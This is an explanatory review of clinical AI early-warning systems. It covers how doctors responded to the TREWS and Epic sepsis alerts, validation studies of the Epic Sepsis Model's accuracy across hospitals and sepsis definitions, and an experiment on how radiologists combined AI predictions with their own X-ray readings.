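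In the adoption data, doctors were 46% more likely to dismiss the alert for a patient with sepsis who scored high on a general measure of severe illness. Very ill patients die more often regardless of who answers the alert, so the unconfirmed group could have had a higher risk of death from the start. Adams and his colleagues adjusted their figures, but they could only account for differences that appeared in the patients' records.

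TREWS was running at all five hospitals, and both studies compared patients there according to what their doctors did with the alert. The randomized trial of CONCERN compared units that displayed the score with units that didn't. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covers a trial in Thailand that compared care with and without another machine-learning sepsis alert. When staff had the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care.

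Later accounts have tended to omit these distinctions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, calls the TREWS study a trial. 24x7's *FDA Approves AI Early Warning System Hospital Sepsis Detection*, from the same year, says the technology "has reduced mortality rates by 18%", but the 18.7% reduction was for patients with sepsis whose alert a doctor confirmed promptly, compared with other patients with sepsis.

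Saria, the senior author of the adoption study, founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells the technology, and both she and Johns Hopkins own equity in it. Under a licence agreement, she, Katharine Henry and the university are also entitled to a share of the revenue. The researchers disclosed these interests, which don't make the figures wrong but are a reason to want a randomized trial run by people with no financial stake in the result.

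The FDA (2026), the American regulator of medical devices, cleared the company's Sepsis Flagging Device on 30 April 2026 after finding it "substantially equivalent" to products already on the market. That finding does not establish that the device saves lives. According to Innolitics (2026), which reproduces the FDA file, clinicians may not use the device as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. The company has not validated it for children, women in labour, patients within 90 minutes of surgery, or trauma patients whom doctors have not yet stabilized.

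All the evidence on adoption comes from one health system. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, describe a Utrecht team's trouble with TREWScore, a 2015 forerunner of TREWS. Its intended patients, inputs and outcome definition were all hard to carry over to another hospital.

### What the clinicians trusted

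Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at one of the five hospitals, a 285-bed community hospital. All 20 preferred TREWS to the alert it had replaced, which applied fixed rules. One doctor called the old alert "irritating" because it kept telling staff to reorder a blood test even after a doctor had ruled sepsis out.

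None of the clinicians fully understood how TREWS worked. Most could not say how it differed from the old alert, except that it used more measurements, and some believed that, like the old alert, it checked whether values had crossed fixed limits. This didn't bother them. One doctor thought it was "more than enough" to know that TREWS was a machine-learning tool that mined data. Few had time to study the starred measurements while treating patients. The Toronto clinicians who considered imaginary alerts had cared more about a model's reasons.

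Clinicians learned what to expect from TREWS by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patient. Many had started using it because a department head or another doctor recommended it. Others wanted to know about its validation, and one emergency doctor asked whether the patients in the validation study were similar to the doctor's own. Clinicians also valued being able to question the development team and have the alert's sensitivity adjusted for their unit. One doctor said that using a tool means applying the judgement of the people who made it.

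When the doctors disagreed with an alert, they went with their own judgement, much as CONCERN's users did. They thought of TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" that brought patients to their attention, but stressed that a doctor can notice things at the bedside that a computer cannot: "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see." A few worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves. The 20 interviewees were probably more favourable than the average clinician, because they had all agreed to be interviewed, used the tool every day, and worked at a hospital whose feedback had shaped it.

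### Waiting for something to verify

That feedback had led the developers to delay the alert. At the hospital covered by the interviews, a high risk score triggered an alert only once the patient's record also contained a sign of organ damage. Henry and colleagues think the delay helped win clinicians' trust, because a doctor who went to the patient would find something that fitted the alert. They argue that clinicians may reject earlier predictions because there is nothing yet to see.

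The delay reduces the time that the model could save. If an alert arrives h hours before doctors would have acted unprompted, and they act on a share a of the alerts for patients with sepsis, the average gain is a × h hours per patient. TREWS doctors confirmed 71% of the alerts they answered on patients with sepsis. If those alerts came two hours ahead (an invented figure), the average gain would be about 1.4 hours. Alerts that came six hours ahead would save more time as long as doctors acted on more than 24% of them.

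Early alerts are wrong more often, since some patients who look risky at that stage will never develop sepsis. Acting on those alerts means giving antibiotics to people who don't need them. Doctors who get used to dismissing alerts they can't confirm at the bedside may also start to dismiss the obvious ones. The choice between an early alert and a verifiable one depends heavily on how fast this happens, which nobody has measured.

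Bayesian Health now promotes its platform as the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it, a claim repeated in *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. The clinicians in the interviews might not act on such an early warning. Asked what would persuade them to treat a patient without apparent symptoms, some wanted evidence from a clinical trial. Others said they would need to see cases in which doctors had dismissed an alert and the patient later turned out to have sepsis.

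In the adoption study, Henry and colleagues identified patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert, started antibiotics within a day of it, and stayed on them for at least four days or until they died or went to another hospital or a hospice. The long course makes it fairly certain that the infection was real. Doctors responded to 2,463 of these patients' alerts within three hours and dismissed 712 of them (29%).

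These dismissals were not necessarily harmful. All 712 patients were on antibiotics within a day, because the researchers had excluded anyone who wasn't. Some doctors may have been treating an infection they didn't consider sepsis, or may have avoided confirming sepsis because doing so leads towards a standard package of treatment that includes large volumes of fluid. But the exclusion also removed any patient who went untreated for more than a day after a doctor dismissed the alert, and a dismissal would have mattered most for those patients.

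Doctors were 28% more likely to dismiss the alert when the patient lacked key symptoms, defined as having at most one clearly abnormal result among temperature, white blood cell count and lactate. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.) The alert could still cite a problem the doctor could verify in these patients, such as failing kidneys, but the doctor might well attribute it to another illness. Alerts could be most useful for these patients, since a doctor would probably suspect sepsis without one in a feverish patient with high lactate.

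The link between key symptoms and dismissed alerts is less solid than the link with severe illness. Before adjustment, doctors dismissed alerts at almost the same rate for patients with and without key symptoms, with a ratio of 1.01. The difference appears only after adjustment for other factors, such as whether the patient was in the emergency department, where doctors dismissed fewer than half as many alerts. The link with severe illness holds before and after adjustment. In very ill patients, an abnormal result has many possible explanations other than sepsis.

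After adjustment, doctors were also about 20% more likely to dismiss an alert on a patient with sepsis if it came between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m. Henry and colleagues suggest that later shifts are busier and that dismissing an alert is quicker than working through the page. CONCERN's users, by contrast, had expected to rely on their score more at night, so people's expectations about their own reliance are worth checking against logs when logs exist.

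### Alerts at Penn, San Diego and Duke

*Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues, 2019) describes a severe sepsis alert used on the general wards of a University of Pennsylvania teaching hospital. The researchers surveyed the nurse and the doctor after each of 362 alerts in late 2016. Half of the nurses and 30% of the doctors replied within six hours.

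| Response after an alert at Penn | Nurses | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thought the patient had sepsis at the time | 13% | 40% |
| Found something new on responding | 24% | 13% |
| Changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Inaccuracy alone doesn't explain this reception. *Machine Learning to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2019) reports a positive predictive value of 29% for the Penn alert, slightly better than TREWS's one in four, though Penn used a stricter definition of sepsis. The Penn alert also missed about three quarters of cases, but doctors don't receive alerts for those. The 89% for TREWS and the Penn survey results also measure different things. A doctor who opened the TREWS page and dismissed the alert as worthless counts towards the 89%, but the Penn survey would have recorded that doctor as unimpressed.

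Timing seems a better explanation. An alert adds nothing new if the doctor already suspects sepsis, as 40% did, and is hard to believe if the patient looks well. It helps most between those two points. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract with earlier figures from the Penn survey, reports that the share of doctors who found the alert helpful rose from 13% at six hours to 33% at 48 hours. Doctors may have come to value the alert as the patient's illness developed. However, 83 doctors answered the first survey and only 30 the second, so the percentages represent about eleven people and then ten. The rise could be entirely due to doctors who found the alert unhelpful not answering the second survey.

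The University of California San Diego uses a more recent model, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments. When it predicts sepsis, nurses get a pop-up and doctors see a note on the department's tracking board. Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, collected 114 responses after alerts in 2023, from about half of the people they asked. On the alert's usefulness, 38% of responses were positive, 39% neutral and 23% negative. Among doctors with up to five years' experience, 14% said the alert had changed what they did for the patient, but none of the more experienced doctors did. The respondents included 49 doctors in training, so the 14% is probably seven or eight people.

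Ramesh and colleagues first concluded that nurses and less experienced staff saw more benefit in the alert, although nurses and doctors had not differed significantly in how useful they found it. The version published in 2025 mentions only the less experienced staff.

Few doctors at San Diego changed what they did because of an alert, yet *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* notes that the introduction of the alerts was associated with a 17% relative fall in deaths from sepsis. If the alerts caused some of that fall, they may have done so through the nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that nurses passed about 55% of the alerts on to doctors, and that those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. A doctor who acts on a nurse's concern may not attribute the decision to the alert.

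Duke University Hospital chose to have nurses relay warnings from its sepsis model to doctors. The system, Sepsis Watch, predicts sepsis in the emergency department up to four hours ahead. Rapid-response nurses elsewhere in the hospital monitor its patient list, check the records of those at high risk, and telephone the senior emergency doctor. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors. Four of the 15 had helped develop the programme.

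The nurses trusted the model more than the doctors did. One nurse explained that many patients who came to her intensive care unit from the emergency department had appeared on Sepsis Watch. But she would have seen few of the model's false alarms, because a patient wrongly flagged for sepsis is much less likely to end up in intensive care. The emergency doctors did see the false alarms, and one remembered two patients who went to intensive care without a call.

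Another doctor complained that the model gave too much weight to blood cultures, a test for infection, and that a call came an hour later "every single time I order blood cultures". The doctor agreed with the model about these patients but found the agreement useless, because the model seemed to be repeating the doctor's own suspicion. TREWS's developers may have avoided some of this by leaving antibiotics out of the model. CONCERN's users, by contrast, mostly counted agreement in the score's favour.

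Duke's doctors distrusted predictions when they could see no signs of illness. A nurse disagreed, saying that "we're trying to catch it before it's unstable" and that many people didn't understand this. But the nurses also hesitated. When there was little in the record to go on, they often waited for more results before they called. The developers at Johns Hopkins built a similar delay into their software.

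Several of Duke's doctors asked to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the model had caught. Some TREWS users said similar evidence would persuade them to act earlier. Doctors would take a long time to collect it on their own. Over the two years, clinicians answered an average of about 14 TREWS alerts each. They dismissed 2,215 alerts for patients who met the criteria for sepsis, an average of about one each. A doctor may never learn that the patient met the criteria, but a hospital can find all of these cases in its records and tell the doctors concerned. It would also need to report correct dismissals, which made up about seven in eight by the researchers' criteria, because a doctor who heard only about the misses would come to trust the alert too much.

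## The Epic Sepsis Model: disputed accuracy and unanswered alerts

Doctors answered 89% of the alerts from TREWS. At another American health system, staff reportedly acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a far more common model, the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company, includes the model in its electronic record software, which serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Researchers began disputing the model's accuracy in 2021, and Epic has since released a better version. Whether staff were wrong to ignore the alerts depends largely on how accurate the model was.

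The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model dates from 2018. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 20 minutes. Emily Barey, who directs nursing informatics at Epic, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model had 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders, other illnesses and earlier hospital visits. In Epic's own comparison with SIRS, an older checklist of temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cells, the model found about 10% more patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 27% fewer patients.

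Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. For this figure, its developers identified sepsis cases from hospital billing and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who tested the model, objected that hospitals bill differently and that a model built this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognize sepsis, although they miss some cases.

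### The Michigan validation

Singh, Andrew Wong and others at Michigan published their test in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. They defined sepsis much as Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) do, and found it in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

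The researchers also counted the patients whom an alert might have helped. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed did receive antibiotics in time.

| Stays with sepsis | Antibiotics in time | Antibiotics not in time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the model | 660 | 183 | 843 |
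| Not flagged | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

Clinicians gave timely treatment to about two thirds of the patients with sepsis, while the model flagged one third. The comparison isn't fair, because clinicians also give antibiotics to many patients who turn out not to have sepsis, and the table leaves those patients out. But it does show how little the model could have added, since it flagged about 21% of the patients whom clinicians were slow to treat. To find those 183 patients, staff would have had to respond to about 6,900 flagged hospital stays, or 38 for each patient found.

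MedCity News (2021) reported that the model caught only 7% of the sepsis cases that clinicians had missed. The model caught 183 such cases, but they are 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, including those whom clinicians treated promptly. It therefore caught more than 7% of the cases clinicians missed, though it still did poorly.

Epic disputed the conclusions in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. It said a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms, and that each health system has to find its own setting. Epic also cited the 183 patients as people clinicians might have missed without the model.

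The reply about thresholds is weak. Michigan's own hospital committee had chosen 6 for its alerts, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have raised the share of cases the model missed above 67% and left its AUROC at 0.63.

Epic had better evidence from a randomized study at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, where staff treated some emergency patients with the model's warning on display and others without it. Barey told Siwicki that patients with sepsis received antibiotics almost an hour sooner when staff had the warning, and that the hospital ended the trial early and turned the warning on for everyone. Trials that stop early tend to overstate benefits, and this one took place in an emergency department, where sepsis is easier to predict than on the wards. Still, a mediocre model might well help if a hospital responds well to its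 alerts, and at MetroHealth a team of doctors and pharmacists handled them.

### Scores before and after a doctor's suspicion

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, went back to the Michigan records to test how well the model did before clinicians began to act. They used 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The records don't show when a doctor first suspected sepsis, so the researchers looked for orders that usually follow such a suspicion, which were antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate measurements. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

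The researchers gave each stay the highest score the model had produced up to a cut-off point, then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

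The AUROC of 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, when a warning is useless. The AUROC of 0.62 agrees with the 2021 result, and the 0.47 is no better than chance. At that stage, 5% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so an alert gave staff almost no information about a patient's risk.

A model can look accurate because it relies on doctors' orders. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and doctors order blood cultures for 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. A program that flagged everyone with a blood culture order would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94%. Its AUROC, which for a yes-or-no flag is the average of the two, would be 0.87. Yet the program would use no information beyond the order itself, so its flags would always match the doctors' decisions to test, and it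 could never warn a doctor who had not already ordered the test.

Epic's model is less crude, but its inputs included antibiotics, and its results are consistent with it having picked up clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues tested it using only the scores from before a given order. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, for scores from before the blood culture, which doctors tend to order when their suspicion is strong. It was still 0.61 for scores from before the first order for fluids. Jenna Wiens, the computer scientist who led the work, told the University of Michigan that she suspected some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

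Copying can't explain the whole fall, because prediction is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less information. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the same step in which Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So about 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost may reflect the difficulty of the task, which leaves roughly 0.06 for its dependence on orders. The method may also have slightly understated both models' accuracy, because half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis typically stayed more than three days and had far more chances to reach a high score. The study is strong evidence that the first version gave Michigan's doctors almost no early warning,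 but weaker evidence about why.

Personal validation can seriously mislead doctors when their own orders affect the model's score. A doctor who suspects sepsis, orders a culture and antibiotics, and then sees the score climb will probably count this as a success for the model. But the orders themselves may have raised the score. One of Duke's emergency doctors suspected this was why a call followed every blood culture. The agreement is informative only if the score was already high before the doctor ordered anything, which the timestamps in the record would show.

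### A second version, and four hospital systems

Epic released the second version of the model in 2022. It adds up the output of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients' records. Epic also replaced the billing codes used to define sepsis in training with Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires signs of organ damage in a patient whose doctors have ordered a culture and antibiotics. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organizations still used the original.

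Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Andrew Wong had also led the 2021 validation. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth |
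| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This is an improvement on the original version, which ran in the background on the same patients and had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. More importantly, the new version's AUROC barely fell when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so its ranking of patients doesn't seem to depend much on whether doctors already suspected sepsis.

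The results are less impressive once the excluded cases are included. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. A model that catches 60% of the remaining 70% catches about 42% of all cases. As in the TREWS study, cases that clinicians missed altogether weren't counted either, so the results can't be used to tell whether the model finds them.

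Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested how much the model's measured performance depends on the definition of sepsis. They ran the second version on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. They then compared the same scores against each definition.

| Definition | Usual purpose | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
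| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

One definition of sepsis yields more than twice as many cases as another, and the model's AUROC ranges from good to excellent depending on the definition. Hospital staff who see an AUROC of 0.94 in one study and 0.85 in another can't conclude that the models differ, because the studies may have defined sepsis differently. For the same reason, a doctor who thinks an alert was wrong can't be sure that a researcher would agree.

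Dutta and colleagues also found that the AUROC depends heavily on which patients researchers include. In two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Few of these patients were at risk, and the model could easily rank them below the sick ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all visits. A doctor on a ward sees only admitted patients, and might reasonably rate the model lower than its published AUROC suggests.

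The threshold scores are the best argument for local validation, which means testing a model on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, and MetroHealth would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14. This would have happened even though both hospitals were using the same product, with a published validation.

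Testing the model once is also not enough. When the pandemic began, alerts from the first version rose by 43% across 24 hospitals, according to EHRIntelligence, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled elective surgery. A threshold that was tolerable in 2019 may have produced too many alerts by the spring of 2020.

Local validation is easier for large hospital systems, which have the analysts and the cases. But the two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had only 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in five and a half months, which was enough to estimate the AUROC at between 0.86 and 0.92. Running the model silently for half a year would delay its use at a small hospital and take some staff time, but the hospital would learn far more about the model than its doctors could from their own patients.

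### One verdict per patient or one per alert

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 31,951 stays at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where the model was running silently and without local retraining. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when scored per patient but 0.62 when scored per prediction.

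The per-patient figure uses one score for each patient, which is the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. For the per-prediction figure, the researchers checked every patient every hour. They compared the highest score of the past two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight, then averaged the results over the hours. At an alert threshold of 25, the model raised about six false alerts for each correct one when the researchers counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions.

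Two invented patients show where the extra false alerts come from. Anna never develops sepsis, but her score is above the threshold at 12 of her hourly checks. Ben develops sepsis 30 hours after admission, and his score is above the threshold from hour 2 to hour 6 and again from hour 24 to hour 29. Counted per patient, the model has one false alarm and one success, so its positive predictive value is 50%. Counting each prediction separately gives 17 false alerts, 12 for Anna and five from Ben's early run, when his sepsis was still a day away. Only Ben's last six alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value falls to 26%.

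Length of stay also affects how accurate the model appears. Half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm, while patients with sepsis typically stayed almost a week. In the hourly analysis, patients drop out when they go home, so the model has to rank those still in hospital, who are generally sicker and harder to tell apart.

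Other studies found a smaller gap. The per-prediction AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon at the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, and 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham. Those hospitals had retrained the model, and Tufts' hour-by-hour averaging is probably a harsher test. Which figure is more relevant depends on the alerts a hospital shows its staff. The per-patient figure is closer to their experience if they see only the first alert of each stay, and the per-prediction figure is closer if they see every alert, most of which will be wrong.

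Many hospitals try to reduce the burden of alerts by muting the model for some hours after each one. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, although it could not make the remaining ones more accurate. At Tufts, muting for the same period lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Patients who will develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early, which then mutes the model as sepsis approaches. The lower AUROC probably exaggerates the harm, because a nurse who has examined a patient after the early alert may watch that patient more closely. But hospitals that mute alerts should check whether they are missing useful ones.

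### Where the 13% comes from

The 13% figure appears in the 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which attributes it to "one major system" in 2023. The commentary cites *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) as its source. That study compares the accuracy of six general deterioration scores on the wards of Yale New Haven Health, not how staff respond to sepsis alerts. The commentary also misdescribes a Michigan result. It gives 63% as the model's performance before clinicians suspected sepsis, but that figure is for the period before patients met the formal criteria. The AUROC before clinicians acted was 0.47.

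The 13% figure seems to come from a talk by Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven and a co-author of the comparison. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) reports her as saying that the Epic Sepsis Model fired more than 140,000 times across the system in the first ten months of 2023, and that staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts. She said that with eCART, by contrast, nurses completed a sepsis screen or a worry assessment for over 90% of patients with a raised score. AgileMD sells eCART, the deterioration score that Yale adopted and that came first in the comparison. Dana Edelson, who led the comparison, co-founded the company. A seller's summary of a talk is weak evidence for a figure now in the medical literature, but a hospital can easily count acknowledged alerts, and the figure may well be right.

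Even so, the percentage is hard to interpret. The 140,000 alerts amount to about 460 a day and presumably include repeated alerts on the same patient. A nurse who examined a patient after the first alert had little reason to acknowledge later ones, and might have examined the patient without acknowledging any. The 89% for TREWS is the share of patients whose alert was answered, so the two percentages measure different things.

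If staff did ignore most of the alerts, the Michigan figures for the first version, which Yale was probably using, suggest that this was fairly sensible. Alerts that came before any order carried no information. Later alerts were right more often, but by then the doctor already suspected sepsis. If each check took five minutes, staff would have spent about three hours on checks for each patient with sepsis whom clinicians were slow to treat. Some hospitals would consider that time well spent, but nurses with other patients waiting might not.

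Trust is calibrated when staff respond more often to the alerts that are more likely to be correct, so low trust in a poor model is not necessarily calibrated. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 alerts are correct and staff acknowledge 130. They would acknowledge about 16 of the correct alerts if they chose at random and could acknowledge nearly all 120 if they chose well, but the response rate would be 13% in both cases. The TREWS records show that doctors confirmed the alerts that were more likely to be right. Nobody has published equivalent data for Yale.

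Epic's public replies date from 2021, before the Yale figure, but they suggest how the company would explain it. Barey accepted that alert fatigue is real, and argued that a hospital should validate the model, then try it live and plan who responds to which alert. By that reasoning, Yale's 140,000 alerts reflect the hospital's settings as much as Epic's model. A hospital does decide who receives alerts and at what score, but changing the threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms, and with an AUROC of about 0.63, no threshold gave a good balance between the two.

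The second version creates the opposite risk. At the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, only the model behind the alerts changed, so staff who had learned to dismiss the old alerts now receive ones that look the same but are right about twice as often. Staff may take a long time to notice, since ten or so alerts are too few to see the difference. A hospital that has validated the new version can tell its staff how often the alerts are now right, and at what point in a patient's stay.

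## How radiologists weighed AI predictions in an experiment

Hospital staff who know how often a model is right still have to combine its prediction with what they see. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists do this by having 227 of them assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes without. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, and they took its predictions into account, but on average seeing the predictions did not make them more accurate.

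### The experiment

Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were on the staff of VinMec, a hospital group in Vietnam. The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Using only the image, it gives a probability for each of several findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions beside them.

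The researchers showed radiologists X-rays alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This information can change how a radiologist interprets an image. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung probably means pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one.

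For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read X-rays of 60 different patients, 15 in each condition. The Vietnamese radiologists read X-rays of the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The other 35 radiologists read X-rays of 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeat readings let the researchers see how a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray changed when they saw the AI's prediction.

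Scoring was difficult because most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test. For example, only imaging can show that a heart is enlarged, short of surgery or an autopsy. The researchers therefore asked five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York to assess every patient, and counted a finding as present if the average probability they gave was above 50%. "Accuracy" in the study means agreement with this panel. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest.

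On these two findings the AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A calculation that optimally combined each radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction reached 0.88, so the radiologists' readings added useful information.

The AI beat 78% of the radiologists when the researchers scored everyone against the panel, but only 43% when they scored everyone against the average opinion of the other participants. The second comparison probably favors the radiologists, since any habit they share counts as correct. Even so, it casts some doubt on the claim that most of them would have done better to copy the AI.

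The table gives the average effect of each kind of information, in percentage points of probability.

| | Distance from the AI's prediction | Distance from the panel's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-ray alone | 21.2 | 22.6 |
| Change when the AI's predictions were added | −4.0 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Change when the history was added | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.9 |

Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists' assessments slightly closer to the panel's. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their assessments towards the AI's but no closer to the panel's, and made the radiologists about 4% slower.

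Seeing the AI's predictions had almost no effect on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions improved the radiologists' assessments when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, but made them worse when the AI was uncertain and its prediction fell in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and led to worse assessments from those who had been confident that the finding was absent. A radiologist who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment would not do worse after seeing an uncertain prediction, because they could give it little or no weight. The losses therefore suggest that the radiologists made mistakes in combining the two.

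### How the radiologists combined two opinions

Agarwal and colleagues describe the mistakes with a formula that the economist David Grether used in 1980 to study how people revise their beliefs. The formula uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5.

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

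The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI gives that prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent. The weights b and d measure how heavily the radiologist weighs the AI's prediction and their own reading, respectively. Someone who reasoned perfectly would have b = d = 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect.

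Setting the weights correctly isn't enough, because the right likelihood ratio for the AI's prediction depends on what the radiologist already knows. The AI and the radiologist look at the same image, and often at the same shadow, so their evidence overlaps. Measuring what the AI adds requires comparing its predictions across X-rays that this radiologist would have read the same way. A radiologist who ignores the overlap uses the likelihood ratio for X-rays in general, as if the AI had examined separate evidence.

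Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding (the base rate), and that a radiologist's own reading puts the probability at 60% while the AI puts it at 80%, with both figures well calibrated. The base rate corresponds to odds of 1/9 and the AI's prediction to odds of 4, so the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by 36. If the radiologist treats that evidence as independent of their own, they multiply their odds of 1.5 by 36, which gives 54, or a probability of about 98%. If they give the AI's evidence half weight (b = 0.5), they multiply by the square root of 36, which is 6, and get odds of 9, or 90%.

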